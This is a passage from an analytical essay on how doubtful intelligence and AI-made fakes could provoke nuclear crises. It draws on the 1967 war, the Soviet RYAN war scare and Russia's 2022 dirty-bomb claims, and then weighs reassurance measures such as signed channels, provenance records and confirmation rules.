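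The first two cases predate modern AI, and AI had at most a small part in the third, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI will frighten governments. They do show how leaders respond to reports they have reason to doubt. That response probably depends more on the leaders' situation than on how the report came about. Based on the arguments so far, a state seems more likely to act on such a report if it thinks its forces or command are vulnerable, has little time, already expects an attack, relies on a source it cannot check and has no trusted channel to its rival. Its leaders may also have their own reasons to act.

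### The Israeli brigades of May 1967

In spring 1967 Palestinian groups were carrying out sabotage raids on Israel from Syria, and Israeli leaders threatened to retaliate unless Syria stopped them. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria the previous November. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria. Accounts of the number range from ten to thirteen brigades, according to *The June War* (1992) by Richard Parker, who was political counsellor at the American embassy in Cairo in 1967.

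Egypt mobilized the next day and sent troops into Sinai before it had checked the report. It also sent its chief of staff, General Muhammad Fawzi, to Damascus, and he returned on 15 May. Fawzi told Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amr, Egypt's top commander, that there was no sign of the Israeli troops. Even the Syrians were less alert than a country expecting an attack should be. Amr showed no reaction, and Fawzi began to suspect that the reported Israeli troops were not the main reason for the mobilization.

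On 16 May an Egyptian officer handed the commander of the UN force on the border a letter from Fawzi asking the force to leave its observation posts. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Fawzi wrote that Egypt's troops were ready to act if Israel attacked any Arab country. Egypt soon demanded that the whole UN force leave. Within a week it had also closed the Strait of Tiran, the entrance to the Gulf of Aqaba, to Israeli ships. President Gamal Abdel Nasser knew that Israel would treat the closure as a cause for war. Accounts differ on how likely he thought war was, with figures ranging from 50% to 100%. Israel attacked on 5 June and quickly defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria.

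Egypt had several chances to stop. Israel, the United States and the UN secretary-general all denied the Soviet report. Parker points out that on 15 or 16 May Egypt could have claimed credit for deterring Israel and withdrawn its troops. On 26 May even the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told an Egyptian delegation that "what you achieved is enough", according to minutes in the Wilson Center's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*. Egypt's war minister replied "Nothing" when Kosygin asked what more Egypt wanted.

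American denials did little to persuade Nasser, because by 1966 he had come to believe that the United States was trying to have him killed. His fear of being deceived made him more suspicious of the true denials than of the false report.

It is still unclear why the Soviet Union gave Egypt the report. Soviet officials told Parker in 1990 that it came from their own intelligence system. They said nobody had evaluated it properly, but senior people believed it because it fitted what they already thought about Israel, and passed it to Egypt as a friendly gesture. INSS (2018), an Israeli research institute, calls it a deception and a major step toward war. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* argues that Moscow had no intention of starting a war. Parker also reproduces a CIA report in which a Soviet official said Moscow had wanted to create trouble for the United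 States, but Parker doubts the official was in a position to know.

If the Soviet officials were telling the truth, nobody set out to deceive Egypt, and an unevaluated report gained authority because a superpower passed it on.

Egypt's leaders were also overconfident in their army. In December 1966 their planners had warned that Egypt would not be ready to confront Israel while a third of its forces were tied down in Yemen, and Amr apparently did nothing about the warning. Israel's intelligence chief, Aharon Yariv, also knew about Yemen and concluded that Egypt would not want another war, wrongly assuming that its leaders would take this weakness into account.

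### RYAN and the exercise of 1983

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. The KGB ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of one, in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. The Board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, and concluded that important Soviet leaders genuinely feared a surprise attack.

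The Soviets had some reason to feel exposed. None of their long-range bombers stood ready for immediate take-off, and only 15 to 18% of their missile submarines were usually at sea. The Walker spy ring had shown them that the US Navy could often follow those submarines. In American simulations, a surprise attack left the Soviet Union able to deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it thought it needed. No more than three political leaders could authorize a launch, and they might have had ten minutes to decide.

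By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised the Soviet Union's warning time for American land-based missiles to about 30 minutes. But the United States was about to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners calculated that these would leave Moscow only about eight minutes. They thought the missile had a range of 2,500 km, but its real range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases. The Soviet fear rested partly on an overestimate of a rival's technology, and Geist and Lohn expect states to overestimate their rivals' AI in the same way.

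### A computer that measured danger

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. According to the Board, the model went into service in 1979, held 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, and needed about 200 people to keep it up to date. It gave American power a fixed value of 100. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

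If American power had grown by another 12.5% while Soviet power stayed the same, the score would have dropped to the danger line of 40. An error in the model's weights could also have pushed it there. A partly censored passage in the review mentions a preemptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the model was linked to any military plan, and could not say how much it influenced the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee.

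Soviet forces did become quicker to fire. Before 1980, submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order, and by the mid-1980s they could launch within 20 minutes. In August 1981 Moscow's allies secretly agreed that it could send their forces to war without consulting them first. The chief of the General Staff may also have been hinting in public articles that the military should have some authority to launch, because the country's leaders were old and ill. Under the first of the three views, a state that feels exposed would take measures like these.

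### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which its headquarters practised ordering the use of nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated a step-by-step rise to full alert, according to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025). Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

The Soviet response was unusually large. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists more than 36 intelligence flights, helicopters carrying nuclear weapons to the units that would use them, and a halt to almost all other flying, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Europe, saw signs of the alert but did not raise the readiness of American forces. In 1989 he asked what might have happened if he had. The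 Board praised his decision but called it instinct, because nobody had told him what the Soviet activity might mean.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Simon Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records to argue that Able Archer never brought the world close to war. Several other historians, including Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass and Vojtech Mastny, also doubt the war scare story. Much of it comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, and nobody has found the alarming telegram he described.

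Miles describes RYAN in 1983 as a research project. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not yet been taken. Its final list of 292 warning signs, including full car parks at government offices, blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock, dates from 1986. The Board and Miles may partly be describing different things, since a model of overall strength could have been running for years before anyone agreed on the signs of an imminent attack.

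Events in Moscow also support Miles. The Politburo held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first two meetings after Able Archer dealt mainly with domestic business. The Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Soviet leaders would hardly have let the alert end then if they had expected the exercise to hide an attack.

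Good intelligence helped keep Soviet officers calm. They listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real launch order. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no preparations for war. NATO would have been alarmed to learn how much the Soviets knew, but that knowledge made a mistaken attack less likely. Being scooped can therefore make both sides safer if the secret is that nobody plans to attack.

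There is strong evidence that Soviet leaders worried about their vulnerability over several years and changed their forces in response, but much weaker evidence that they expected an attack during that week in November. Miles relies partly on later interviews with Soviet officials, who had reasons to appear calm, and many Soviet files remain closed. Still, if the leadership had been close to a preemptive strike, we would expect some trace of it in the Politburo's records or the files of Soviet allies.

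American analysts made the opposite mistake. In 1984 they declared that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of war, although they admitted knowing little about how those leaders thought. The Board argued that they should have considered how likely each explanation was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it could do. Even if a real Soviet fear had seemed unlikely, dismissing it could have led to catastrophe.

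### Russia's "dirty bomb" claims

On 23 October 2022, Russian state media reported that Ukraine had almost finished a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material. Ukraine supposedly planned to set it off and accuse Russia of a nuclear attack. Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, repeated the claim that day in calls to his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts.

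Russia was losing ground, and Ukraine's offensive threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro river, according to CSIS's *Six Days in October*. Western governments were already worried about Russia's nuclear threats and had intercepted conversations in its military about using nuclear weapons. They feared that Russia was inventing a Ukrainian plot to justify a nuclear strike.

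The United States, Britain and France publicly rejected the claim within hours. Direct contacts continued on 24 October, when Russia's top general called his American and British counterparts. That day a Russian commander announced that troops were preparing to operate in radioactive conditions. President Biden said on 25 October that he did not know whether Russia was planning to stage an attack and blame Ukraine. Putin oversaw a nuclear drill the next day and repeated the accusation, then said on 27 October that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The explicit warnings stopped on 28 October, and Russian troops completed their withdrawal across the river on 9 November.

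CSIS gives five possible explanations:

- Russia was preparing to use a nuclear weapon;
- it was making a veiled threat;
- it sincerely believed the claim;
- it wanted to frighten its own public into supporting the war;
- it wanted to distract attention from something else.

CSIS finds much of the evidence consistent with preparation and with sincere belief. It considers a veiled threat less likely because Russia made no clear demands and American officials saw no unusual movement of Russian nuclear forces. The lack of movement also seems to count against preparation, though a small strike might have required little visible activity.

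Polina Sinovets is more certain. In an article that Drollette summarizes in the *Introduction* to the *Bulletin*'s March 2026 issue, she argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to promote the claim, so that fear of a nuclear strike would protect the retreating troops. Even if that is right, the deepfakes probably mattered less than the ministers and generals who made the same claim openly.

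American officials could not tell whether Russian leaders were lying, planning an attack or frightened. The United States responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy, and encouraged India and China to speak out against nuclear use. If Russian leaders did fear a Ukrainian plot, an American nuclear alert might have seemed to confirm it.

### Fear or pretext?

Political stakes may explain these crises better than fear does. Leaders who already wanted a confrontation, or some other gain, could have used the intelligence as an excuse.

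The case for this is strongest in 1967. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that Nasser and Amr had told him before 1967 that they wanted to use any suitable situation to get rid of the UN force. Nasser said in a speech on 26 May that he had been authorized to carry out a plan at the right time, and that this time came when Israel threatened Syria. But four days earlier he had told air force officers that there was no plan before 13 May. Parker finds it equally plausible that Nasser and Amr believed the Soviet report and then got carried away by the applause for their first moves.

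In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, suggested distinguishing real fear from bluster by looking at what a government gives up. The Soviet Union had stopped using soldiers to bring in the harvest, kept conscripts in service for longer and converted tractor factories to make tanks. These steps were expensive and unpopular, and a campaign to embarrass Reagan did not require them. Secret orders to KGB stations also fit fear better than propaganda, although the KGB may have exaggerated the danger to increase its own importance. In a study published by the National Security Archive, the CIA admitted that its analysts did not know how far the scare was real and how far Soviet agencies used it for their own ends.

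The test is less useful for the other two cases. Mobilizing was a burden for Egypt, but a state that wanted a confrontation would accept that burden too. Egypt also continued after its own general had found nothing, which counts against its fear being real. Russia did little beyond issuing warnings in 2022, and it stopped once the retreat was going well, which is consistent with a pretext or a threat. But Moscow may have stopped because it thought it had frightened Ukraine out of a real plot.

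A pretext can still affect whether and when a war starts. Without the Soviet report, Nasser would have found it harder to explain sending Egyptian troops into Sinai that week. Once they were there, Israel had to respond to the troops and the closed strait, whatever Nasser privately believed. Public expectations can also make it hard for leaders to retreat, even from a move that began with an excuse.

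### Comparing the six conditions

The table lists Russia and the United States separately for 2022 because each was judging a different report. Russia said it feared a Ukrainian bomb, while the United States feared what Russia might do under cover of that claim.

| Condition | Egypt, 1967 | Soviet Union, 1981–83 | Russia, 2022 | United States, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces or command thought vulnerable | No, it overrated its army | Yes | Troops near the Dnipro, but not nuclear forces | No |
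| Little time | Enough to check | Minutes in an attack, but years to prepare | Days or weeks | Days |
| Already expected an attack | Yes, on Syria | Feared one eventually; disputed for November 1983 | Unclear | Worried about Russian nuclear use |
| Source it could not check | No | Partly; spies and intercepts helped | Unclear | Could watch Russian forces, but not read intentions |
| No trusted channel to the rival | Yes | Contacts, but little trust | Open lines, but little trust | Open lines, but little trust |
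| Leaders' own reasons to act | Strong | Some | Strong | Weak |
| What the state did | Mobilized and closed the strait | Raised readiness, but did not attack | Issued warnings for six days | Rejected the claim and kept talking |

Distrust of the rival appears in every column. An earlier expectation of attack is also common, as are leaders with their own reasons to act. Only the Soviet Union clearly believed that its nuclear forces were vulnerable and that an attack would leave it minutes to respond. It reacted by making its forces quicker to fire, but did not attack. The wargame teams that could not rely on their launch systems behaved similarly.

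In the one crisis that ended in war, Egypt felt strong, had time to check and had checked. That supports the view that overconfidence is more dangerous than doubt. But Egypt had no nuclear weapons to lose, and Israel struck first. A nuclear-armed state that felt as exposed as the Soviet Union and wanted a confrontation as much as Nasser seems to have would be more dangerous than either Egypt or the Soviet Union, but none of these cases involved such a state.

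We can't separate the effects of some conditions using these cases. The Pershing II made Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable by shortening their warning time, so we can't say whether the vulnerability or the short warning worried them more. Expecting an attack and distrusting the rival also tend to go together, because a government that expects an attack has a reason to disbelieve denials. The United States in 2022 had secure forces, several days to respond and little to gain from escalating, and any of these could explain its restraint. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but the table covers only four states. These crises are also famous because something seemed to come of them, and governments must have checked and quietly dropped many other alarming reports.

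### What AI would make worse

AI's clearest effect is to make such fears harder to check. Fawzi could go to Damascus to find out whether Israeli brigades were massing, but Arden has nowhere to send a general to find out what Belmar's software has learned. Satellite images would now make a report like the one in 1967 easier to disprove, but Amr already had good evidence that it was false, so better pictures might not have changed his mind.

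AI could also make it harder for a country to judge how vulnerable it is. Soviet planners could in principle have corrected their error about the Pershing II's range by studying the missile, but a rival has much less to study when the weapon is software. AI does less to shorten decision time, because it doesn't make missiles fly faster.

A modern version of RYAN would be cheaper, and it might be more persuasive if an AI model explained its warnings in fluent prose. In the 1980s many officials distrusted computers. The head of East German foreign intelligence called the project a "burdensome waste of time", according to Miles, and a senior Soviet official noted that American systems had mistaken geese for missiles. That distrust may have protected them from a bad model, but the Board suspected that the most senior leaders were more easily impressed, because almost all had trained as engineers.

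An automated RYAN would also find more to warn about. If each of RYAN's 292 signs had a 2% chance of appearing on an ordinary day, an average of about six would appear each day. KGB officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they doubted it, and software could collect such reports from the whole world within minutes.

Cloned voices could deepen the distrust between rivals by making officials doubt who is calling. The ministers who took Shoigu's calls in 2022 knew they were speaking to him, even if they thought he was lying.

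AI can give leaders an excuse for war, but not a motive. Nasser's excuse was a report from Moscow that happened to arrive when Israeli threats had made it believable. A leader can now have a suitable video made in an afternoon. If Arden's president already wanted to destroy Belmar's missiles, the video of the launch order wouldn't have to fool the president, only convince enough generals, allies and voters.

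## What could reassure rivals, and where it fails

Reassurance will not stop a leader who wants an excuse for war, but it might calm a government that is genuinely afraid. Arms control treaties now provide less reassurance. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence instead of cooperation, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still thinks AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear questions. Militaries adopt AI slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date within months.

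### Forces that survive being found

Arden's best protection against being scooped, which doesn't require Belmar's cooperation, is to keep missiles on submarines and aircraft as well as on road launchers. Belmar would then have to find all three. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Belmar has secretly learned to find each type. If these breakthroughs are independent, the chance that Arden's whole force is exposed falls from 30% with one type to about 3% with three. But if all three types receive orders over one network and Belmar can read it, a single breakthrough might expose them all.

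Belmar can count many of these weapons from space, but it may see a larger force as a greater threat. The protection also may not last. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials disagree about whether submarines can stay hidden. Pranay Vaddi doesn't think AI is close to making the oceans transparent, though even a 10% rise in risk might change how the United States deploys its forces. Chris McGuire thinks nobody can count on hiding such large vessels for the next five to ten years.

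States could promise not to hunt each other's missile submarines, but Vaddi doubts the United States would. It wants its rivals to feel secure in peacetime, but in a nuclear war it would want to destroy their forces. Nobody could verify the promise anyway, because the sonar and software that find ordinary submarines also find those carrying nuclear missiles.

Weapons are easier to check than software. Belmar could keep the shorter-range missiles it would need for a disarming strike far from Arden's border, and Arden could confirm this by satellite. Belmar could bring the missiles back within days, but Arden would at least have some warning.

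### Leaving nuclear command alone

The two states could also agree not to attack each other's nuclear command networks or warning satellites. An intrusion would then break a clear rule, but Arden might never discover it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles. A treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No such test exists for AI. An intruder who only wants to read Arden's orders also needs much the same access as one who plans to block them.

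The temptation to cheat would be strong. In the 2023 wargame, most teams that could disable the enemy's nuclear command did so once the enemy had invaded. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors, and they exchange lists of them every January. The agreement doesn't clearly protect command posts. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that in 2025 India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

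SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) suggests a smaller first step: nuclear-armed states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilizing. Arden might object to software that follows launchers continuously, for example, but not software that counts them once a week. But Arden would then be telling Belmar what it fears most.

Belmar could also disclose tests in which its tracking software failed, but Arden would see only the failures Belmar chose to show. Horowitz adds that disclosure can help a rival improve its own AI. He thinks the easiest things to share would be safety measures that add no military capability, like the coded locks that stop unauthorized people from using nuclear weapons. It is still unclear how that would work for AI.

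### Promises of human control

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The United States had made a similar promise in 2022, and Britain and France followed. Vaddi would not call the Lima statement an agreement because it was only the same sentence in two governments' accounts of the meeting.

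If Arden believed such a promise, it would have less reason to fear that Belmar's software might start a war by mistake, but it would still have to worry about its own launchers. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves room for AI in the rest of the command system. McGuire wants AI there because he expects it to improve warning and detection. Vaddi imagines a president approving one broad plan, after which autonomous weapons already near the enemy strike their targets without further approval. This would still keep the promise, because a human would have made the initial decision.

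A rival cannot verify the promise from outside. Even an inspector in the command post might not be able to tell whether an officer was making a judgment or just approving whatever the software recommended.

A sceptic would also say states give up nothing by making the promise. McGuire recalls that when he proposed the American version in 2021, defence officials wondered why anyone would let AI make the decision. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up such power, and notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi, can order a launch. The states most tempted by automatic retaliation are the least likely to sign. Kimball wants a binding commitment, with independent audits and regular reports on military uses of AI, which would at least require states to do more than make a promise.

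Progress after Lima was slow. Xi and President Trump met in South Korea in October 2025, but no further talks on AI had taken place by May 2026, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. That month the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue, and in September they announced one on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House text refers to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese text uses the term AI.

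Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons but appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. Their next chance to do so is a meeting in Miami in mid-December.

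On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and made no arms-control commitments, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026).

### Incidents and accidents

Horowitz places more hope in confidence-building measures, which are less formal than treaties and aim to prevent wars that neither side wants. One is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Sixty countries have endorsed its voluntary norms. The declaration may help shape what militaries regard as normal, but it gives Arden no way to check what Belmar does.

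Horowitz also proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the American and Soviet navies used to keep close encounters between their ships from escalating. He judges that the 1972 agreement mildly reduced that risk. Under the new agreement, states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy and could warn each other when one malfunctions. If a Belmar drone strayed towards Arden's missile bases, Belmar could say so before Arden mistook it for a scout.

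It is hard to prove that a software fault was an accident, and nobody can see from outside how autonomous a drone is. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. Belmar could also send a drone on purpose and report a malfunction. If it did so repeatedly, Arden could check where the reported faults happened, because real ones should not occur mainly near missile bases.

The planned US–China channel for AI incidents could serve a similar purpose. American and Chinese security experts warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). But the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the channel can't work until AI companies report serious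 incidents to their own governments and the two governments agree on which ones to pass on.

Past communication channels between rivals have a mixed record. The United States used its hotline to Moscow during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But in 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. The article suggests that a rival's departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning. Hotlines also fail when one side won't answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

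### Knowing who sent a message

Against the fear of being duped, the most developed tool is the digital signature. It shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it:

1. Before any crisis, Belmar creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret, and its ambassador hands the public key to Arden.
2. When Belmar sends a message, its computer reduces the text to a short number called a fingerprint. Changing even a comma gives a different fingerprint.
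3. The computer uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, and sends it with the message.
4. Arden's computer calculates the fingerprint of the text it received, then uses the public key to check it against the signature. If they match, someone with the private key signed exactly that text.

Small numbers show how this works in RSA. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the text's fingerprint is 4. Belmar raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16. Arden cubes 16, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint, so the signature is good. If someone had changed the text and its fingerprint were now 5, the two would not match. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key, so real keys are hundreds of digits long. Since the December disclosure, a cautious state would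 want post-quantum signatures, or secret codes exchanged by hand.

A digital signature check would have exposed the fake Umerov if the officials he called had refused to talk outside the signed channel. But a valid signature doesn't show that a message is true. A president planning an attack can sign a promise of peace, and anyone who steals the president's key can sign one too. An enemy could also resend an old message unless each message includes a date and serial number.

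A signature also wouldn't make live video of Belmar's garrisons more convincing, since Belmar could sign a fake. But Arden could ask Belmar to let Arden's military attaché visit a garrison of Arden's choice within the hour, which would be harder to stage. If a peaceful Belmar would pass this test 90% of the time and a Belmar about to attack would pass only 20% of the time, a pass would lower Arden's estimate of the chance of attack from the earlier 53% to 20%.

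### Knowing where a video came from

Provenance records apply the same method to pictures. A camera attaches a signed record of the time and device to each file, and editing software adds a signed entry for every change, so anyone can check the file's history.

The records are easy to lose, because many websites strip them out and a screenshot doesn't carry them. A forger can also point a signing camera at a screen showing a fake, and the camera will correctly sign the footage as something it filmed. If Belmar's government controls the camera, Arden has to trust Belmar's keys.

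A missing record is only weak evidence of a fake until most cameras make such records. Suppose Arden thinks a video is as likely to be fake as genuine, and 1% of fakes carry a valid record. If only 10% of genuine videos have one, a missing record raises the chance of a fake from 50% to 52%, but if 95% have one, it raises the chance to 95%. Records therefore suit official statements, which governments could always sign. They would not help much with Arden's video, which looks like a leak, because nobody expects a leaker to include a signed record of the file's origin.

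### Asking about a suspect video

Arden could ask Belmar about the video. Under an agreed procedure, Arden would send the file's fingerprint over the signed channel. Belmar would reply within minutes and then offer something Arden could check, such as a visit to the missile base named in the video. Meanwhile, neither side would move its nuclear forces.

Belmar would call the video a fake even if it were about to attack, so only the evidence it offered would count. If the video is genuine, Belmar would also learn from being asked about it that it has a leak. A third party could release fifty fakes at once to keep both governments busy while time ran short.

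India and Pakistan could clearly use such a procedure. Shahwana Binte Sohail, writing for CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, notes that the region's existing confidence-building efforts address traditional military threats, not AI-made fakes. She proposes shared rules for identifying synthetic media and wants states to be able to confirm or reject suspect material within minutes.

The Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline, which their operations chiefs used on 10 May 2025 to arrange the ceasefire. In June 2026 serving officials from both countries joined semi-official talks in Colombo on crisis communication (Yousaf, *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, 2026). But in an October speech Mazhar Jamil, an adviser to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, was still calling for a crisis-management mechanism, and complained that India gives no notice of its submarine missile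 tests (Arab News, *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture*, 2026). India invited Pakistan to a regional meeting in Delhi that month, but officials said the invitation had nothing to do with the two countries' relations (Hindustan Times, *18 months after Operation Sindoor, India invites Pakistan for SCO event*, 2026).

### Whether to wait for confirmation

A state can also protect itself from fakes by requiring independent confirmation before it raises its alert level or fires. Suppose each of Arden's sources detects 90% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights.

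| Rule for raising the alert | False alarms | Real attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| One source is enough | 5% | 90% |
| Two sources, and both must agree | 0.25% | 81% |
| Three sources, and any two must agree | 0.7% | 97% |

With two sources, Arden avoids nearly all false alarms but misses almost one attack in five. With three, it has fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks than with one, as long as the three sources are independent.

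Confirmation takes time, and analysts disagree about whether a state can wait for it. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, and Dumbacher would put accuracy before speed. Militaries, however, are trying to move faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. But faster analysis could also allow a slower decision, since, as Vaddi notes, the president may have more time to think if AI detects an attack sooner.

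The losses assumed for Arden earlier (80 for striking first, 90 for being attacked with its launchers hidden, and 200 for being attacked with them found) show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an hour's checking always shows whether Belmar is attacking. If it isn't, Arden loses nothing. If it is, Arden strikes after the check, unless Belmar's missiles arrive first. The table gives the probability of the missiles arriving within the hour, if Belmar is attacking, above which striking at once has the lower expected loss.

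| Arden's belief that Belmar has found its launchers | If the chance of attack is 53% | If the chance of attack is 77% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Checking is always better | Checking is always better |
| 0.5 | Checking is always better | 37% |
| 1 | 59% | 20% |

A state with hidden forces always has time to check whether a warning of attack is real, but a state that feels exposed and already thinks an attack likely may not. The exposed state is also the most likely to act on a fake warning. Asking it to slow down without first making its forces safer would leave it open to a real attack.

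The table leaves out how Belmar would react to the rule. If Belmar is looking for an opportunity to attack and knows that Arden will spend an hour checking, it may try to finish its attack within that hour. But if Belmar is mainly afraid that Arden will fire in haste, the same rule gives it a reason to hold back. To tell which effect would be stronger, Arden would have to know Belmar's intentions, which it cannot see.

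Arden could apply a strict rule to launches and a looser one to dispersal, though dispersal might still alarm Belmar. Keeping some launchers in the field all year would avoid a sudden move, but it would lead to more accidents and a greater risk of theft. Britain and France do something similar by always keeping at least one missile submarine at sea. India is developing the same practice, and Jamil told a London audience that it points to an Indian first-strike posture.
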